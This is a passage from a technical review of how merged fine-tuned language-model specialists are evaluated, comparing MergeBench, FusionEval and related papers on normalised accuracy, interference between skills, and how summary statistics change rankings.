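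The formula also affects how to read comparisons between weak and strong base models. He and colleagues report that the best merges recover about 80% of the specialists' performance on pretrained models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, and more than 90% on those of 8 and 9 billion. Merges also recover more on instruction-tuned models than on pretrained ones. They suggest that larger models have more room for several skills, and that specialists built on an instruction-tuned model stay closer together.

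Both explanations are plausible, but a stronger base model usually also has a higher b, which raises normalised accuracy even if merging works no better. In Ilharco and colleagues' image models, for example, the small ViT-B/32 averages 48.3% before fine-tuning and 90.2% after it, while the large ViT-L/14 averages 64.8% and 94.0%. A merge that kept exactly half of the gain would have a normalised accuracy of about 77% on the small model and 84% on the large one. Readers can allow for this in MergeBench's main chart, which marks each group's base-model performance with a line, but not in tables that list only the merges' percentages.

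### When the specialist barely beats the base model

The share of gain kept is unreliable when the specialist gained little over the base model. In the last table, the multilingual specialist is only 1.01 points better than the base model and the merge is 1.39 points better, so the share is 138%. A task arithmetic merge of the same specialists scores 42.26% instead of 42.11%, which raises the share to 152%. A difference of 0.15 points in accuracy between the two merges therefore produces a difference of about 15 points in the share.

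One such result can change the ranking of methods. Yang and colleagues also tested TSV-M, a method that works with the main directions of the specialists' weight changes, and combined it with OrthoMerge-G, a version of their own technique. Averaged over all five categories, TIES keeps 66% of the gain and this combination keeps 63%. Without the multilingual tests, TIES keeps 47% and the combination keeps 50%. The order depends on the multilingual scores, which differ by 0.22 points. With all five categories included, normalised accuracy is 74.4% for the combination and 73.7% for TIES.

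The MATH-500 results in the same paper are more extreme. For these merges, the researchers trained specialists with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. The base model solves 17.8% of the problems and the mathematics specialist solves 19.4%, a gain of eight problems out of 500.

| Merge | MATH-500 score | Normalised accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
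| TIES | 18.8% | 97% | 63% |
| Task arithmetic | 21.0% | 108% | 200% |
| DARE | 22.6% | 116% | 300% |
| TSV-M | 0.6% | 3% | −1,075% |

The share correctly shows that TSV-M did far worse than the base model, but it is too large to average with other results. Normalised accuracy is easier to interpret for this benchmark, and the raw scores are the easiest.

If fine-tuning made the specialist worse than the base model, the denominator is negative, so a lower merged score produces a higher share of gain kept. Suppose the base model scores 50%, the specialist 48% and the merged model 46%. The share is −4 / −2 = 200%, although the merged model is the worst of the three. Researchers should therefore calculate the share only for skills in which the specialist clearly beats the base model, and give raw scores for the rest.

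### Dividing by something else

He and colleagues divide the merged model's score by the base model's score for general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation, which no specialist trained on. On MMLU without its mathematics and coding questions, Yang and colleagues report 55.00% for the base model and 54.52% for the TIES merge, or 99% of the base score. The ratio is less useful for trained skills, because the base model may score near zero on them. Relative to the base model, the same merge improved instruction following by 176% and mathematics by 78%, even though it gained more points in mathematics.

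In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare a merge on each skill with whichever specialist in the pool scores highest on that skill. This prevents a merge from looking good only because the intended specialist was weak. Across three of MergeBench's pools, with five skill categories each, the specialist trained for the skill scored highest in 12 of the 15 cases. In the other three, a specialist trained for something else scored higher.

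Tung and colleagues also subtract instead of dividing. Their "residual expert gap" is the number of percentage points by which the merge falls short of the strongest specialist, or zero if it doesn't fall short. Over seven merging methods and the three pools, the gap averaged 12.13 points:

- instruction following: 22.97 points
- safety: 16.77
- coding: 9.52
- mathematics: 9.13
- multilingual: 2.27

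The gap avoids the problem of small denominators. It also never goes below zero, so an unusually good result in one skill can't cancel a loss in another. But it lacks the correction for difficulty that normalised accuracy was meant to provide. A nine-point gap is a small loss if the specialist scores 80% and a large one if it scores 20%.

Because the gap stops at zero, it can also hide a decline. The paper's method, SigMerge, repairs a finished merge by adding back some of the specialists' largest weight changes, mostly for the skills with the largest gaps. It reduced the average gap to 5.77 points, but it lowered the mathematics score of a DARE merge of the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct specialists from 81.7% to 80.2%. Both scores are above the strongest specialist's 79.0%, so the gap was zero before and after.

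Normalised accuracy compares one merged model with a whole set of specialists, each used only for what it does best. Someone who can run only one model also needs to know whether the merge is better than any single specialist. In Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B results, the merge of all five specialists averages 46.8% over the ten benchmarks, while the best single model, the instruction-following specialist, averages 42.2%. The merge's average is therefore 111% of the best single model's, but only 78% of the 60.1% that the five specialists average on their own tests.

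Normalising first gives a less favourable result for the merge. The instruction-following specialist has a normalised accuracy of 100% in its own category, 96% on the multilingual tests, 81% in coding, 60% in safety and 32% in mathematics. These average 73.8%, and the merge of five models averages 73.9%. By this measure, the merge is almost no better than the specialist alone, although it is far better at mathematics and far worse at following instructions. An average normalised accuracy of 74% doesn't show that merging was worthwhile unless the paper also reports the unmerged models' averages by the same formula.

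Dividing a merged model's score by that of a jointly trained model isolates the accuracy lost to merging, because both models have to fit every skill into one network. The two baselines give similar results on the eight image tasks, where the TIES merge reaches 81% of the separate specialists' average accuracy and 83% of the joint model's. A badly trained joint model would inflate the merge's normalised accuracy, just as a weak specialist does.

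## Which specialists help and harm each other when merged

Testing a merge of five specialists shows how much of each skill survives, but not which of the other four specialists caused a loss. Finding the cause requires merging smaller groups and comparing the results. Wang and colleagues did this for MergeBench's five skill categories. They used task arithmetic to merge every group of two, three, four and five specialists, producing 26 merged models per base model, and tested them all on the same benchmarks.

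### Ten pairs of specialists

The table shows one benchmark per skill on Llama-3.1-8B. Each row gives the result for that skill's specialist alone, then for its merges with each of the other four specialists. All figures are percentages, and the HarmBench figures are refusal rates.

| Skill tested | Alone | With coding | With mathematics | With instruction following | With multilingual | With safety |
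|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 54.3 | – | 49.4 | 54.9 | 39.6 | 50.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.8 | 40.6 | – | 44.2 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 54.5 | 36.8 | 26.8 | – | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Multilingual (translated MMLU) | 54.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 54.2 | – | 50.0 |
| Safety (HarmBench) | 81.6 | 86.3 | 54.1 | 83.8 | 75.6 | – |

The safety of a merged model depends heavily on which specialist the safety specialist is merged with. Adding the coding specialist raises refusals by almost five points. Adding the mathematics specialist lowers them by more than 27 points and raises the attack success rate from 18.4% to 45.9%. This merge also hurts mathematics, with the lowest MATH-500 score of the four pairs that include the mathematics specialist.

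Other pairs affect the two skills unequally. The merge of coding and instruction following solves 54.9% of HumanEval+, one problem more than the coding specialist alone, but its IFEval score drops from 54.5% to 36.8%. Instruction following loses at least 15 points in every pair. It also had the largest average gap in the 2026 tests by Tung and colleagues, followed by safety.

Merging the coding specialist with the multilingual specialist causes the biggest loss in coding, cutting HumanEval+ from 54.3% to 39.6%, but this may not reflect a loss of programming ability. The same merge scores 55.0% on MBPP+, less than a point below the coding specialist. The multilingual specialist has the same split by itself, with 8.5% on HumanEval+ and 54.0% on MBPP+. Since it solves more than half of the short Python problems in MBPP+, it can probably still program. HumanEval+ requires the model to continue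 a half-written function, and the multilingual specialist may do so in a form that the test program can't run.

Some merges beat both of their sources on a skill that neither source trained on. The instruction-following specialist scores 27.1% on GSM8K and the multilingual specialist scores 21.5%, yet their merge scores 54.3%. Merging the coding and instruction-following specialists produces a similar jump, to 53.9%. The base model may already have been able to solve many of these problems, in which case each round of fine-tuning may have suppressed this ability in a different way, and averaging may have weakened both changes.

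### What recurs on the smaller model

Here are the same merges on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Skill tested | Alone | With coding | With mathematics | With instruction following | With multilingual | With safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 41.5 | – | 33.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 27.4 | 19.2 | – | 18.4 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 35.1 | 34.0 | 26.3 | – | 26.6 | 31.6 |
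| Multilingual (translated MMLU) | 44.1 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 44.7 | – | 45.5 |
| Safety (HarmBench) | 89.1 | 48.8 | 36.9 | 62.5 | 48.8 | – |

Merging with the mathematics specialist again harms refusals the most, and the mathematics specialist again loses a large part of its MATH-500 score when merged with the safety specialist. The mathematics specialist also harms instruction following the most on both models, though on the smaller one the multilingual specialist harms it almost as much.

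Most of the favorable results on the 8B model don't recur on the 3B model. The coding specialist, which raised refusals on the 8B model, cuts them from 89.1% to 48.8% on the 3B model. The instruction-following specialist now harms coding, and the multilingual specialist goes from the most harmful partner for HumanEval+ to the least harmful. The jump on GSM8K also disappears, with the merge of instruction following and multilingual scoring 6.4%, close to the weaker of its two sources. Coding and safety were therefore compatible in one pair of specialists trained from one base model, but they are not compatible in general.

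On the 8B model, a quick test of the partner specialist on a skill predicts fairly well how much merging will damage that skill. On MATH-500 and translated MMLU, the merged pairs rank in exactly the same order as the partners' own scores. The safety specialist, for example, solves only 1.6% of MATH-500 by itself and harms mathematics the most. The partner's own score does not predict refusals. The mathematics specialist refuses slightly more HarmBench prompts than the coding specialist (36.6% against 33.1%), but their merges with the safety specialist differ by 32 points. On the 3B model, the partner's score is a less reliable guide for the other skills as well.

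### Merging more than two

As more specialists join a merge, each one usually keeps less of its own skill. For each merge size, the next table shows the average across all Llama-3.1-8B merges that include the specialist for the skill tested.

| Benchmark | Alone | Two merged | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 54.3 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 27.2 |
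| IFEval | 54.5 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| Translated MMLU | 54.0 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| HarmBench refusals | 81.6 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 54.2 | 42.8 |

Most of the drop in IFEval score comes with the first partner, while refusals fall by about 10 points with each specialist added after that. Part of the decline is due to dilution, since the total weight is fixed and each task vector gets half of it in a pair and a fifth in a merge of five.

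Dilution can't explain why the mathematics specialist makes merges less safe, however. Fifteen of the 8B merges contain the safety specialist. The seven without the mathematics specialist refuse between 68.4% and 86.3% of HarmBench prompts, and the eight with it refuse between 42.8% and 54.1%. The ranges don't overlap, even though one merge without mathematics has four members and one with it has only two. Leaving mathematics out of the full merge raises refusals from 42.8% to 74.4% but lowers the MATH-500 score by more than half. On the 3B model the ranges overlap, and the averages are closer, at 47% without mathematics and 37% with it.

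Results from merging two specialists are a poor guide to how each one affects a larger merge. Adding mathematics to the 8B coding specialist lowers HumanEval+ by five points. But removing mathematics from the merge of five also lowers it, from 42.1% to 36.0%, even though the coding specialist then gets a larger share of the coefficients. The mathematics specialist may offset some of the damage that the multilingual and safety specialists do to coding. Practitioners choosing members for a merge of five therefore need to test groups of that size, for instance by leaving out one member at a time.

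Wang and colleagues summarize these data more positively. Averaged over all benchmarks and all groups of a given size, the 8B score rises from 41.1% for single specialists to 46.9% for the merge of five. The average rises even though each specialist's own skill declines, because a single specialist is poor at the four skills it didn't train on and a merge is passable at most of them.

The same difference matters for the paper's main result, a formula for loss based on 10,866 merged models. For a given model size, the expected loss after merging k specialists drawn at random is

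expected loss = L∞ + A / (k + b)

Here L∞ is the loss the merge approaches as specialists are added, A measures how much adding specialists can reduce it, and b is a small correction. The 1/k shape comes from averaging. If specialists are drawn at random, the variance of their average update shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and for a smooth loss, so does the expected penalty for that variance. In a pool of nine specialists, five or six were enough for about 90% of the improvement. The formula describes an average over groups, so it can't be used to choose a particular group.

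### Related subjects help each other

Wang and colleagues added specialists one at a time to DARE merges of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and measured how each addition changed the loss in nine subjects. Science specialists helped one another most. Adding the biology specialist lowered the chemistry loss by 0.076 on average, and adding physics lowered the biology loss by 0.074. For comparison, the mean loss over all nine subjects fell from 0.521 with one specialist to 0.463 with eight merged.

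Specialists had small, mostly negative effects on other subjects. The algebra specialist raised the physics loss by 0.026, the largest harm between any two subjects. Mathematics specialists as a group slightly harmed science on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models but slightly helped it on the 7-billion-parameter one. Code slightly helped discrete mathematics and geometry.

The resulting advice is to improve a science skill by adding other science specialists, and a mathematics skill by adding mathematics or code specialists. This advice is based on loss, which measures how well a model predicts the words of a written solution, not whether it reaches the right answer. The specialists were also all trained on solutions written by the same model. Safety and instruction following, which declined most in the benchmark tests, weren't among the nine subjects.

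### How the merging coefficient trades one skill for another

When two task vectors conflict, the merging coefficients determine which skill loses more. *BYOL* provides the clearest published example, merging a Chichewa specialist with the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The coefficients on the Chichewa task vector and the general instruction-tuning vector sum to 1. Raising the Chichewa coefficient from 0 to 1 moves the merged model from the instruction-tuned Gemma to the Chichewa specialist.

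| Chichewa coefficient | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chichewa average of 36.91 |
| 0.3 | English average at its highest, 66.38 |
| 0.6 | Mean of the two languages at its highest, 58.08 |
| 0.7 | Chichewa average at its highest, 51.73 |

English and Chichewa both do best when the Chichewa specialist is merged with the ordinary Gemma model. Adding some of the specialist improves English slightly over ordinary Gemma, and adding some of ordinary Gemma improves Chichewa over the specialist. Between merge weights of 0.3 and 0.7, one language improves as the other gets worse.

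The trade-off between the languages is mild here. At the team's chosen coefficient of 0.6, the Chichewa average is 50.89, which implies an English average of about 65.3, so each language is within about a point of its best. The Māori specialist shows a similar pattern. A flat optimum like this helps anyone who can't tune the coefficient precisely, but the averages cover a dozen benchmarks that may not all peak at the same coefficient. As the earlier discussion of translated tests noted, scores on the Chichewa mathematics problems fall much more at high coefficients than scores on the multiple-choice questions do.

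Merging also reverses most of the Chichewa specialist's losses outside the two languages. On a translated knowledge test, the unmerged specialist loses accuracy in many other languages, and the merged model regains nearly all of it. On ToxiGen, the test of toxic text, the ordinary Gemma model scores 81.5, the specialist 42.5 and the merged model 77.6.

### One multilingual specialist, two very different losses

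In *ACE-Merging*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged three Llama 3 specialists, one each for coding, mathematics and languages other than English. They tested multilingual ability with XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and reported Chinese and Vietnamese scores separately. The percentages in brackets compare each merge with the specialist in the first row.

| Model | Chinese | Vietnamese | GSM8K | HumanEval |
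|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for the skill | 27.2 | 42.2 | 74.0 | 49.4 |
| Plain average | 8.4 (31%) | 32.7 (78%) | 73.6 (99%) | 46.3 (94%) |
| Task arithmetic | 8.1 (30%) | 32.9 (78%) | 73.1 (99%) | 46.3 (94%) |
| ACE-Merging | 16.4 (60%) | 37.7 (89%) | 69.8 (94%) | 50.6 (102%) |

With plain averaging, the merged model keeps 78% of the same specialist's score in Vietnamese but only 31% in Chinese. The mean of the two, 54%, is not accurate for either language. The large loss in Chinese also suggests that MergeBench's multiple-choice tests may miss such losses, since multilingual scores on those tests hardly change whichever models are merged.

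ACE-Merging roughly doubles the Chinese score but loses about four points on GSM8K, so it too involves a trade-off. The paper's average of 89.4% for the method includes a fifth benchmark, MathQA, which tests mathematics but uses the coding specialist as its reference. All three merges score within 1% of that reference, so including MathQA raises every average but does little to distinguish the methods.

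### Do stronger base models merge better?

MergeBench concludes that merging works better on stronger base models, whether larger or instruction-tuned. The average normalised accuracies it reports over the five categories are below, with the best method for each base model in bold. "IT" marks the instruction-tuned versions.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3B | Llama 3B IT | Llama 8B | Llama 8B IT | Gemma 9B | Gemma 9B IT |
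|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Stitch | 76.8 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 96.1 | **91.7** | 95.1 | **92.7** | 100.1 |
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 76.1 | 90.6 | 68.3 | 95.9 | 90.6 | **95.2** | 91.2 | 105.0 |
| Consensus TA | 74.7 | 90.5 | 75.5 | 91.6 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 87.2 | **106.5** |
| Task arithmetic | 70.3 | 89.9 | 72.9 | 93.9 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 104.6 |
| RegMean | **76.9** | **91.6** | **80.7** | 97.6 | 80.6 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
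| TIES | 61.7 | 87.0 | 63.0 | **98.6** | 81.4 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 101.1 |
| Plain average | 66.4 | 89.9 | 57.0 | 94.4 | 81.1 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.3 |
| DARE | 66.1 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 95.9 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 91.8 |
| Fisher merging | 68.4 | 88.8 | 61.8 | 92.1 | 80.3 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 98.1 |

The claim about instruction tuning is well supported. The instruction-tuned version has a higher figure than its pretrained counterpart in 35 of the 36 comparisons, with RegMean on Gemma 9B the only exception.

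Among pretrained models, the larger model scores higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is RegMean on Llama, which drops by 0.1 points. Among instruction-tuned models, all nine methods score lower on the 8B Llama than on the 3B one, with drops from 0.5 points for Consensus TA to 7.2 for RegMean. On Gemma, eight of the nine methods improve with size. The claim by He et al. that all methods do better on larger models in both families is therefore very nearly true for pretrained models, but ten of the 18 comparisons between instruction-tuned models contradict it.

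The different training recipe for MergeBench's larger models may be partly responsible, since its higher learning rate could leave the specialists further from the base model and from each other. But the 9B Gemma specialists were trained with the same recipe and merged better than the 2B ones, so the recipe can't fully explain the result.

Normalised accuracy also overstates how well merging works when the base model is already strong, as the previous section showed. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues' 26 merges of Gemma-2-2B specialists all refuse between 80.6% and 90.3% of HarmBench prompts, whether or not they include a safety specialist. Their Llama specialists for other skills refuse far less often, which suggests that the Gemma starting model had already learned to refuse and that much of the performance that remains after merging did not depend on the merge.

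As an independent check on the effect of size, the loss formula gives limited support to the claim that larger models are easier to merge. After merging all nine specialists, the mean loss falls from 0.739 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.430 on the 32-billion-parameter one, which Wang and colleagues count as evidence for the claim. But a larger model would have a lower loss without any merging, so A, the part of the loss that depends on how many specialists are merged, is more relevant. For biology, A is 0.173 on the smallest model and 0.177 on the 32-billion one. Only code shows a clear fall, from 0.074 to 0.046. To come within 0.01 of the lowest achievable loss, a merge needs eight specialists on the small model and five on the large one for code, and about 18 on both for biology.

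The choice of merging method matters most on the base models where merging works worst. On the pretrained 3B Llama, the methods range from 57.0% to 80.7%, and on its instruction-tuned version from 91.6% to 98.6%. Five methods come first on at least one base model, and TIES is last on one and first on another. Localize-and-Stitch has the best average over all eight base models, 89.7%. RegMean leads on three of the four smaller base models but drops behind other methods on the larger ones. He and colleagues suggest that larger models already have broadly useful internal representations, which would leave less to gain from matching the specialists' outputs layer by layer.

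### Three proposed causes of interference

Many merging methods are based on the assumption that specialists harm each other mainly where they push the same weight in opposite directions. Such sign conflicts are common, but the TIES paper showed that many of them involve changes that neither skill needs. MergeBench allows a rough test of how much they matter. TIES resolves these conflicts and task arithmetic doesn't, so TIES should usually do better if they cause most of the damage. It beats task arithmetic on three of the eight base models and averages 84.8%, compared with 87.2% for task arithmetic. The test isn't clean, because TIES also discards small changes and has more settings to tune. Still, sign conflicts look like one cause of the damage among several.

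Yang and colleagues point to a related effect. When updates partly cancel, their average is smaller than the updates themselves, and the merged model drifts back towards the base model. The length of an average can never exceed the average length:

length of (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n ≤ (length of u₁ + … + length of uₙ)/n

The average of several task vectors is shorter than their average length unless they all point the same way, so merging shrinks them even when they don't oppose each other. If five task vectors have equal length and lie at right angles to each other, their average is 1/√5 as long as each of them, or about 45%. Since task vectors tend to be nearly at right angles, any plain average of several specialists will be weak.

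Yang and colleagues' method, which merges rotations of the weight matrices, corrects for this by multiplying the average by

c = (sum of the lengths) / (length of the sum)

For the five updates at right angles, c is √5, or about 2.2, and the merged update regains its full length. But rescaling can't recover changes that cancelled. If one specialist's update raises a weight and another's lowers it by the same amount, their sum is zero at any scale. Rescaling also leaves the balance between specialists unchanged, so it helps when the merged update is too small but not when one specialist dominates it.

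One specialist can dominate the merged model if fine-tuning changed its weights much more than the others'. This probably contributed to the one-sided result for Choudhary and colleagues' two safety specialists.

Xu and colleagues report an experiment with more models. Their method builds on RegMean's formula, in which a matrix C summarises the inputs to each specialist's layer. RegMean calculates C from data, whereas Xu and colleagues estimate it as ΔWᵀΔW, where ΔW is the specialist's weight change. The reasoning is that in a linear layer trained on squared error, each example changes the weights by an amount proportional to the error times the input, so the accumulated change contains some information about the inputs. But the estimate grows with the square of the change, so a specialist whose weights moved twice as far counts four times as much, whether or not its inputs justify this.

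When the specialists' changes differ enough in size, the method rescales every C to the same total. Adding this step raised the average score on standard text-classification tasks from 80.05 to 88.04 for RoBERTa-Large and from 68.72 to 71.50 for GPT-2. For an image model, the changes were similar in size, so the step never took effect and the score stayed at 89.91.

This is good evidence that unequal size does harm, at least in a method that squares that size. The step also changes a term that stabilises the calculation, so equal sizes may not account for all of the gain. The language models are small and the tasks are older. For the Llama 3 specialists, Chinese and Vietnamese scores rose and GSM8K scores fell, as one would expect if the mathematics specialist had been dominating the merge, but the published scores alone can't confirm that it was.

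Differences in task vector length might also explain the conflict between mathematics and safety in the pairs above. A mathematics specialist with a very long task vector would keep its skill after merging and overwrite the safety specialist's refusals. But this doesn't easily explain why the safety specialist also damages mathematics, or why the mathematics specialist barely affects the coding specialist's score on the 8B model. Measuring the five task vectors, rescaling them to the same length and repeating the ten merges would show how much of the pattern depends on length.

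In the MergeBench paper, He and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models merge better because their specialists share more of their training. On this account, instruction tuning has already moved the weights towards following requests, so specialist training changes them less and the specialists end up closer together. The 35 comparisons out of 36 are consistent with this, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that an instruction-tuned model is already good at several of the tested skills. The distances between specialists would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

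For smaller models, He and colleagues propose a lack of capacity, because the skills compete for fewer weights. The 3B refusal rates in the pair table fit this explanation, since they drop steeply with every partner, but it doesn't fit the instruction-tuned Llama models, where the smaller one merges better.

None of these causes yet gives a reliable way to predict a loss from the weights. Marczak and colleagues found their strong correlation in image classifiers. In FusionEval, Cai and colleagues looked for a similar relation in language models and found no single weight statistic that tracked the loss of tool use. This may be partly because a badly formatted tool call and a forgotten skill both score zero, even though the weight changes that cause them may have little in common.

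## Why a single score misleads, and what can replace it

A merged model can lose most of one skill and still have an average score close to that of its specialists, because gains on other tests offset the loss. Cai and colleagues designed FusionEval to expose such cases. For each model, they report the mean normalised accuracy over eight benchmarks and the worst-case retention, which is the lowest of the eight normalised accuracies.

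| Model | Qwen3-4B mean | Worst | Qwen3-8B mean | Worst | Llama-3.2-3B mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.908 | 0.472 | 0.961 | 0.466 | 0.506 | 0.142 |
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 0.894 | 0.478 | 0.977 | 0.580 | – | – |
| DARE | 0.890 | 0.464 | 0.941 | 0.471 | 0.565 | 0.152 |
| DELLA | 0.880 | 0.471 | 0.990 | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.114 |
| AdaMerging | 0.848 | 0.470 | 0.928 | 0.463 | – | – |
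| TIES | 0.819 | 0.454 | 0.940 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.132 |
| Fisher merging | 0.729 | 0.542 | 0.677 | 0.442 | – | – |
| RegMean | 0.690 | 0.460 | 0.746 | 0.471 | – | – |
| Plain average | 0.663 | 0.512 | 0.778 | 0.505 | – | – |
| Joint training | 0.741 | 0.596 | 0.773 | 0.590 | – | – |
| Sequence distillation | 0.784 | 0.649 | 0.826 | 0.615 | – | – |
| MOPD | 0.899 | 0.708 | 0.955 | 0.859 | – | – |

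DELLA deletes weight changes at random, keeping larger ones more often, and averages the remaining changes that agree in sign. The last three models in the table are not merges. Both kinds of distillation start from the jointly trained model and train it further to imitate the specialists. In sequence distillation, the model is trained on answers the specialists generated in advance. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the model generates its own answers, and the specialist for the relevant skill provides a target probability for each token. This takes far more computing time than merging.

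On Qwen3-8B, the DELLA merge does far worse than the tool-use specialist on tool use, although its mean of 0.990 is the highest and suggests that merging lost almost nothing. It scores 37.8% on the tool-use test, where the tool-use specialist scores 67.5% and the other four specialists score between 28.4% and 29.8%, so it keeps only about a fifth of the tool-use specialist's lead over the best of the others. On Llama-3.2-3B, DELLA has the best mean of the methods tested but also the lowest worst-case retention.

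Tool use has the lowest retention ratio for all eight training-free methods on Qwen3-8B and for seven of the eight on Qwen3-4B. Moving from the 4B to the 8B model raised task arithmetic's mean from 0.908 to 0.961, but its worst-case retention fell slightly, from 0.472 to 0.466.

### The same scores under different summaries

The full results for DELLA and MOPD on Qwen3-8B show how the high mean comes about.

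| Benchmark | Specialist | DELLA | Ratio | MOPD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 1.01 | 67.9% | 0.91 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.02 | 59.8% | 0.88 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 47.3% | 59.7% | 1.26 | 45.9% | 0.97 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.5% | 51.3% | 1.18 | 42.6% | 0.98 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.9% | 58.2% | 1.10 | 45.5% | 0.86 |
| IFEval | 84.6% | 71.9% | 0.85 | 80.3% | 0.95 |
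| IFBench | 42.0% | 39.2% | 0.93 | 46.1% | 1.10 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 67.5% | 37.8% | 0.56 | 66.9% | 0.99 |

DELLA beats the specialists on the five reasoning benchmarks by a total of 0.58 and falls short on the other three by a total of 0.66. The net shortfall of 0.08 over eight benchmarks puts the mean 0.01 below 1. The merge became better at programming than the coding specialist, and in the average this gain offsets nearly all of the loss in tool use.

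Other ways of combining the same eight ratios give different results. The next table shows four of them for this pair and for the two models with the highest means on Qwen3-4B. Apart from the published means and worst cases, the figures are calculated from the rounded benchmark scores.

| Summary | 8B: DELLA | 8B: MOPD | 4B: task arithmetic | 4B: MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over eight benchmarks | **0.990** | 0.955 | **0.908** | 0.899 |
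| Geometric mean | **0.965** | 0.952 | 0.884 | **0.891** |
| Mean over five skills | **0.958** | 0.949 | 0.872 | **0.889** |
| Mean with ratios capped at 1 | 0.918 | **0.943** | **0.895** | 0.889 |
| Worst case | 0.561 | **0.859** | 0.472 | **0.708** |

Each summary implies a judgement about which gains can make up for which losses. In the ordinary mean, a gain of 0.1 on any benchmark cancels a loss of 0.1 on any other. Mathematics, coding and instruction following also get a quarter of the weight each because they have two benchmarks each, while science and tool use get an eighth each. Averaging the benchmarks within each skill first gives every skill a fifth of the weight, which is a more defensible default because the number of benchmarks for a skill usually reflects which tests exist, not how much the skill matters.

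The geometric mean multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. This mean penalises a large loss more than the ordinary mean does, but not enough to put MOPD ahead on the larger model.

Capping the ratios at 1 gives a merge no credit for beating a specialist. This suits someone who wants to know whether the merge preserved its sources' abilities, and it limits how much a merge benefits from being compared with a weak specialist. But the cap can also hide useful improvements. DELLA solved 59.7% of the older LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.3% for the coding specialist, an improvement that a programmer would notice.

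The ordinary mean favours the merge on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the worst case favours MOPD on both. The other measures favour different models at the two sizes. Capping favours MOPD on Qwen3-8B but the merge on Qwen3-4B, where capping removed little from task arithmetic's score. The geometric mean and the mean over skills favour the merge on Qwen3-8B but MOPD on Qwen3-4B. A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore pick either model as the better one from the same test results.

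### Why the choice of reference can change the ranking

Computer engineers faced this problem when they compared processors by running several programs on each and dividing its running times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace showed in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean of these ratios can rank the same machines differently depending on which machine is the reference, and they recommended the geometric mean instead.

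The reason is easy to see from the formula. If m₁ to mₙ are the merged model's scores and s₁ to sₙ are the reference scores, then

geometric mean of the ratios = (m₁ × … × mₙ)^(1/n) / (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The denominator is the same for every merged model, so changing the reference scales all the results equally and doesn't change their order. With the arithmetic mean, changing the reference can change the order, because tests with low reference scores get more weight.

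In the Qwen3-4B results, whether task arithmetic or MOPD has the higher arithmetic mean depends on the reference scores. When their scores are divided by the specialists' scores, task arithmetic averages 0.908 and MOPD 0.899. When they are divided by the scores of a model made by simply averaging the five specialists, task arithmetic averages 1.399 and MOPD 1.417. The averaged model scores 33.8% on tool use, about half the tool-use specialist's score, and dividing by this low score gives extra weight to tool use, where MOPD is furthest ahead. MOPD's geometric mean is about 0.8% higher than task arithmetic's with either reference.

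This matters for merging because the specialists used as the reference can change. If another team retrained the tool-use specialist and got a weaker one, it could rank the same merged models differently. The geometric mean removes that dependence, but a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, and scores close to zero are common when small models take hard tests. Good results elsewhere can also still hide a bad loss, as with DELLA's 0.965.

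### An average in which safety cancels out

An average can also leave out a skill by accident. This happened in the Llama-3.1-8B results of Wang and colleagues, whose average rises from 0.411 for single specialists to 0.469 for the merge of all five. Their detailed results have eight columns for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multilingual tests, and four for safety, which give a harm rate and a refusal rate on each of WildGuardTest and HarmBench. On each test, the two rates add up to exactly 1, so together they contribute the same amount to the average however safe the model is.

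For the merge of all five specialists, the two mathematics scores add up to 0.951, the two coding scores to 0.990 and the three multilingual scores to 1.441, while the instruction-following score is 0.251. The eight ability scores therefore come to

0.951 + 0.990 + 1.441 + 0.251 = 3.633

and the four safety figures to

0.386 + 0.614 + 0.572 + 0.428 = 2.000

The average of all twelve is (3.633 + 2.000) / 12 = 0.469, which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the other four means (0.411, 0.443, 0.456 and 0.462). Safety therefore contributes 2/12, or 0.167, whether a model refuses every harmful request or none. The paper describes reversing any metric where lower is better. If the researchers had reversed the harm rates, safety would have made up a third of the average, and the last figure would have been 0.476.

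For Llama-3.1-8B, the mistake makes little difference to the main trend. Averaging the eight ability scores with the two refusal rates gives a similar rise, from 0.396 to 0.468.

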